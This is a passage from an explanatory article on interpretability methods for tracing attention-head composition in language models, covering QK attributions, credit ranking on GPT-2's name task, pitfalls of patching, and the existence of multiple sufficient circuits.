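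On the name task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average trace to 154 links, from 639 with a 2025 version of the method. In Gemma-2 2B, the average fell from 7,086 to 215. The smaller sets still accounted for the attention, so many links in the earlier traces were probably spurious.

The newer method also handles rotary position encoding by applying the rotation to the token vectors instead of the QK matrix, so the same channels work at every distance. But when an MLP block wrote the relevant signal, the method does not trace what caused the block to write it.

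### Splitting a score into features

Singular directions show where a signal travels but not what it means. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) splits attention scores into parts that are easier to describe. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and people can often tell what it responds to, such as bananas or first names.

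If the destination has features with directions $f_i$ and strengths $a_i$, and the source has features with directions $g_j$ and strengths $b_j$, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, f_i^T W_{QK}\, g_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

For example, if a "yellow" feature at the destination has strength 2, a "banana" feature at the source has strength 3, and $f^T W_{QK}\,g$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions.

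They also measure how much each head contributes to the link between one feature and another. With features at every layer, a link passes through at most one head per step. Without the intermediate features, the number of possible chains of heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers in between.

Their most detailed example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. When asked to answer yes or no, the model says "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. The researchers found no clear evidence of the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out that bananas are yellow and then compares this with the colour in the question.

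Two sets of heads attend from the colour word to "banana". Features for "banana" and "yellow" raise the attention scores of one set, the concordance heads, and lower those of the other, the discordance heads. With "red" in place of "yellow", the effects reverse. When the concordance heads attend to "banana", they write a feature for plausible properties, which leads to a "correct answer" feature and then to "Yes". The discordance heads write a feature for statements that don't fit together, which leads to "No".

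To test this, the researchers used the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the queries of these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either type could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement.

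The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to "5", and a feature for numbers five apart plays the role that "yellow" played before. The researchers again saw no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum.

The banana example shows which features determine the attention. To call it composition between heads, one also needs to know that an earlier head wrote one of those features, since a "yellow" feature at the word "yellow" could come straight from the embedding or an MLP block.

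An induction example comes closer. When Haiku repeats the name "Aunt Mary Sue", a "Mary" feature at the destination interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the source. The source feature is the kind of mark that a previous-token head would provide through K-composition. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", the researchers traced the mark on "Sally" to heads that attend from first names to the titles before them. The induction heads also attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they don't rely only on an exact token match.

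Kamath and colleagues point out several limits. QK attributions explain a single attention score, but attention also depends on the scores of competing tokens, and finding the features that suppress attention elsewhere still takes manual inspection. The features also fail to capture parts of the residual stream, which can hide a step. In a multiple-choice question, this kept the researchers from finding out how the model had recognised the correct option. The links they trace through MLP blocks may also hold only for the prompt they studied. To stop the model repeating "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many.

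### Ranking keys, queries and values separately

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, describe a method that also covers V-composition. Like sparse attention decomposition, it needs only one forward pass. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit, which they call credit, and passes this credit backwards.

1. At a head, divide the credit among the source positions according to how much each one contributed to the head's output.
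2. Divide each position's credit into three equal parts, for the key, the query and the value.
3. Within each part, divide the credit among the earlier components. For keys and queries, use their contributions to the attention score. For values, use their contributions to the value vector.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

One can also start at a particular head instead of at the answer and rank the components that feed that head. The equal split in step 2 is a choice, so the ranks compare heads within one kind of composition but don't show which kind matters most to the later head.

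Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested the ranking on 100 name-task prompts in GPT-2 small. They left out heads in the first layer and looked for the highest-ranked head of each known type.

| Earlier heads | Later heads | Later heads' input | Median rank | How often found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | Name movers | Queries | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition | Name movers | Keys | 10 | 48% |
| Duplicate-token | S-inhibition | Values | 1 | 95% |
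| Induction | S-inhibition | Values | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token | Induction | Keys | 3 | 98% |

The known links rank near the top for the right kind of composition. The S-inhibition heads rank first for the name movers' queries but only tenth for their keys, which matches the path-patching results. The method did not use those results to rank the heads, so the match is good evidence that it can distinguish the three kinds of composition.

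Including first-layer heads made most of these ranks worse. The S-inhibition heads fell from first to third for the name movers' queries, and the previous-token heads fell from third to seventh for the induction heads' keys. Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran matched control prompts with three different names to test whether the first-layer heads did anything specific to the task. The following figures are shares of the credit that reaches a group of later heads, across all three kinds of composition.

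| Earlier head | Later heads | Name task | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0, duplicate-token | S-inhibition | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| L5H5, induction | S-inhibition | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| L0H11, first layer | S-inhibition | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| L4H11, previous-token | Induction | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| L0H9, first layer | Induction | 8.30% | 10.00% |

When no name repeats, the heads from the known circuit lose most of their credit, while the first-layer heads keep theirs. The first-layer heads therefore seem to contribute to every prompt, much like a constant bias. They would have looked like the most important in the table if we had used only the name-task prompts.

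A head that contributes on every prompt may still be necessary for this task as well as for many others. The control shows only that the head's contribution isn't specific to repeated names. It also requires a prompt that removes the task and keeps everything else. Chen, Plaat and van Stein had no such prompt for a second known circuit, in which GPT-2 completes the end year of an event. In that circuit, the known links ranked well only after the researchers excluded the first-layer components.

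They also tested a simpler measure of how strongly one component affects the keys of later heads: the standard deviation, across source positions, of the component's contribution to the attention score. Unlike the composition score, this measure is zero when the contribution is the same at every source position. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they removed individual components from the input to later attention layers. Removing components with higher values generally damaged the model's predictions more, with average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 among components in the same layer.

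### From a changed output to a composed pair

Patching the link between two heads and checking whether the answer changes is not enough to establish whether they compose.

Redundancy can hide a real link. Suppose two previous-token heads each add 8 to the score of the right source, which has four competitors with scores of 0. Patching out one head lowers the attention on that source from nearly 100% to 99.9%. Patching out both lowers it to 20%. Each head seems irrelevant when patched out alone, even though no backup head switches on to replace it. Patching out groups of heads can reveal such links, but there are far too many groups to test them all.

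Patching can also suggest links that the model doesn't normally use, because the later head may respond unusually to a replacement unlike anything it normally receives. Taking the replacement from a similar second input makes this less likely, and the random-head control helps to show whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect.

A real effect may still be indirect. The effects of Wang and colleagues' patches could pass through MLP blocks, so the later head may have used new information that a block wrote in response to the patch. Holding the MLP blocks fixed would isolate the direct link, which the product of the two heads' matrices describes. If the effect then disappeared, the heads would still be part of the same computation, but the composition score would be measuring a connection that didn't produce the effect.

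Measuring the later head's attention as well as the model's answer helps in all these cases. If the heads are K-composing, patching the later head's key should move its attention away from a particular source. If the answer changes without that shift in attention, the change probably has a different explanation.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues question whether a task has a single circuit. They looked for sets of links in GPT-2 that can perform the name task when all other links are set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its links.

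The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 links and shared only 96, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Both circuits chose the right name every time, and removing either one from the model left accuracy at about 46%. In 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 links in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. The circuits from 20 searches without the penalty had 20 links in common.

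The results don't quite establish the researchers' conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in the normal model. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 links in place, yet the model then fails. Either the 96 shared links are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. In the latter case, the model's parts can carry out the second mechanism, but the model doesn't normally use it.

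The smallest circuit they found illustrates the difference. It has three links: from the embedding to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. It gives the right name 86.7% of the time. L10H7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With nothing entering its queries or keys, it should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice.

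This would be enough to pass the test, which only requires "Mary" to rank above "John". A name that isn't in the sentence would keep its full score and could rank above both. The circuit also contains no link between heads, so it provides no evidence about the composition that Wang and colleagues found in the full model.

Circuits overlap more when they have to pass a stricter test. Chen, Jin and colleagues also used Edge Pruning, a method that fills removed links with activations from another input or with averages instead of zeros. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined links when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Much of the variety therefore comes from using a loose test, but more than one circuit passed even the stricter test.

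Their theoretical explanation is that many different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same result. Suppose six links each add 1 to the logit difference, and a total of 3 is enough for the right answer. Any three links suffice, so there are 20 minimal circuits, and some have no links in common. But the intact model uses all six links, and measuring each link's contribution would show this. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit would return three of them and leave out three that contribute just as much.
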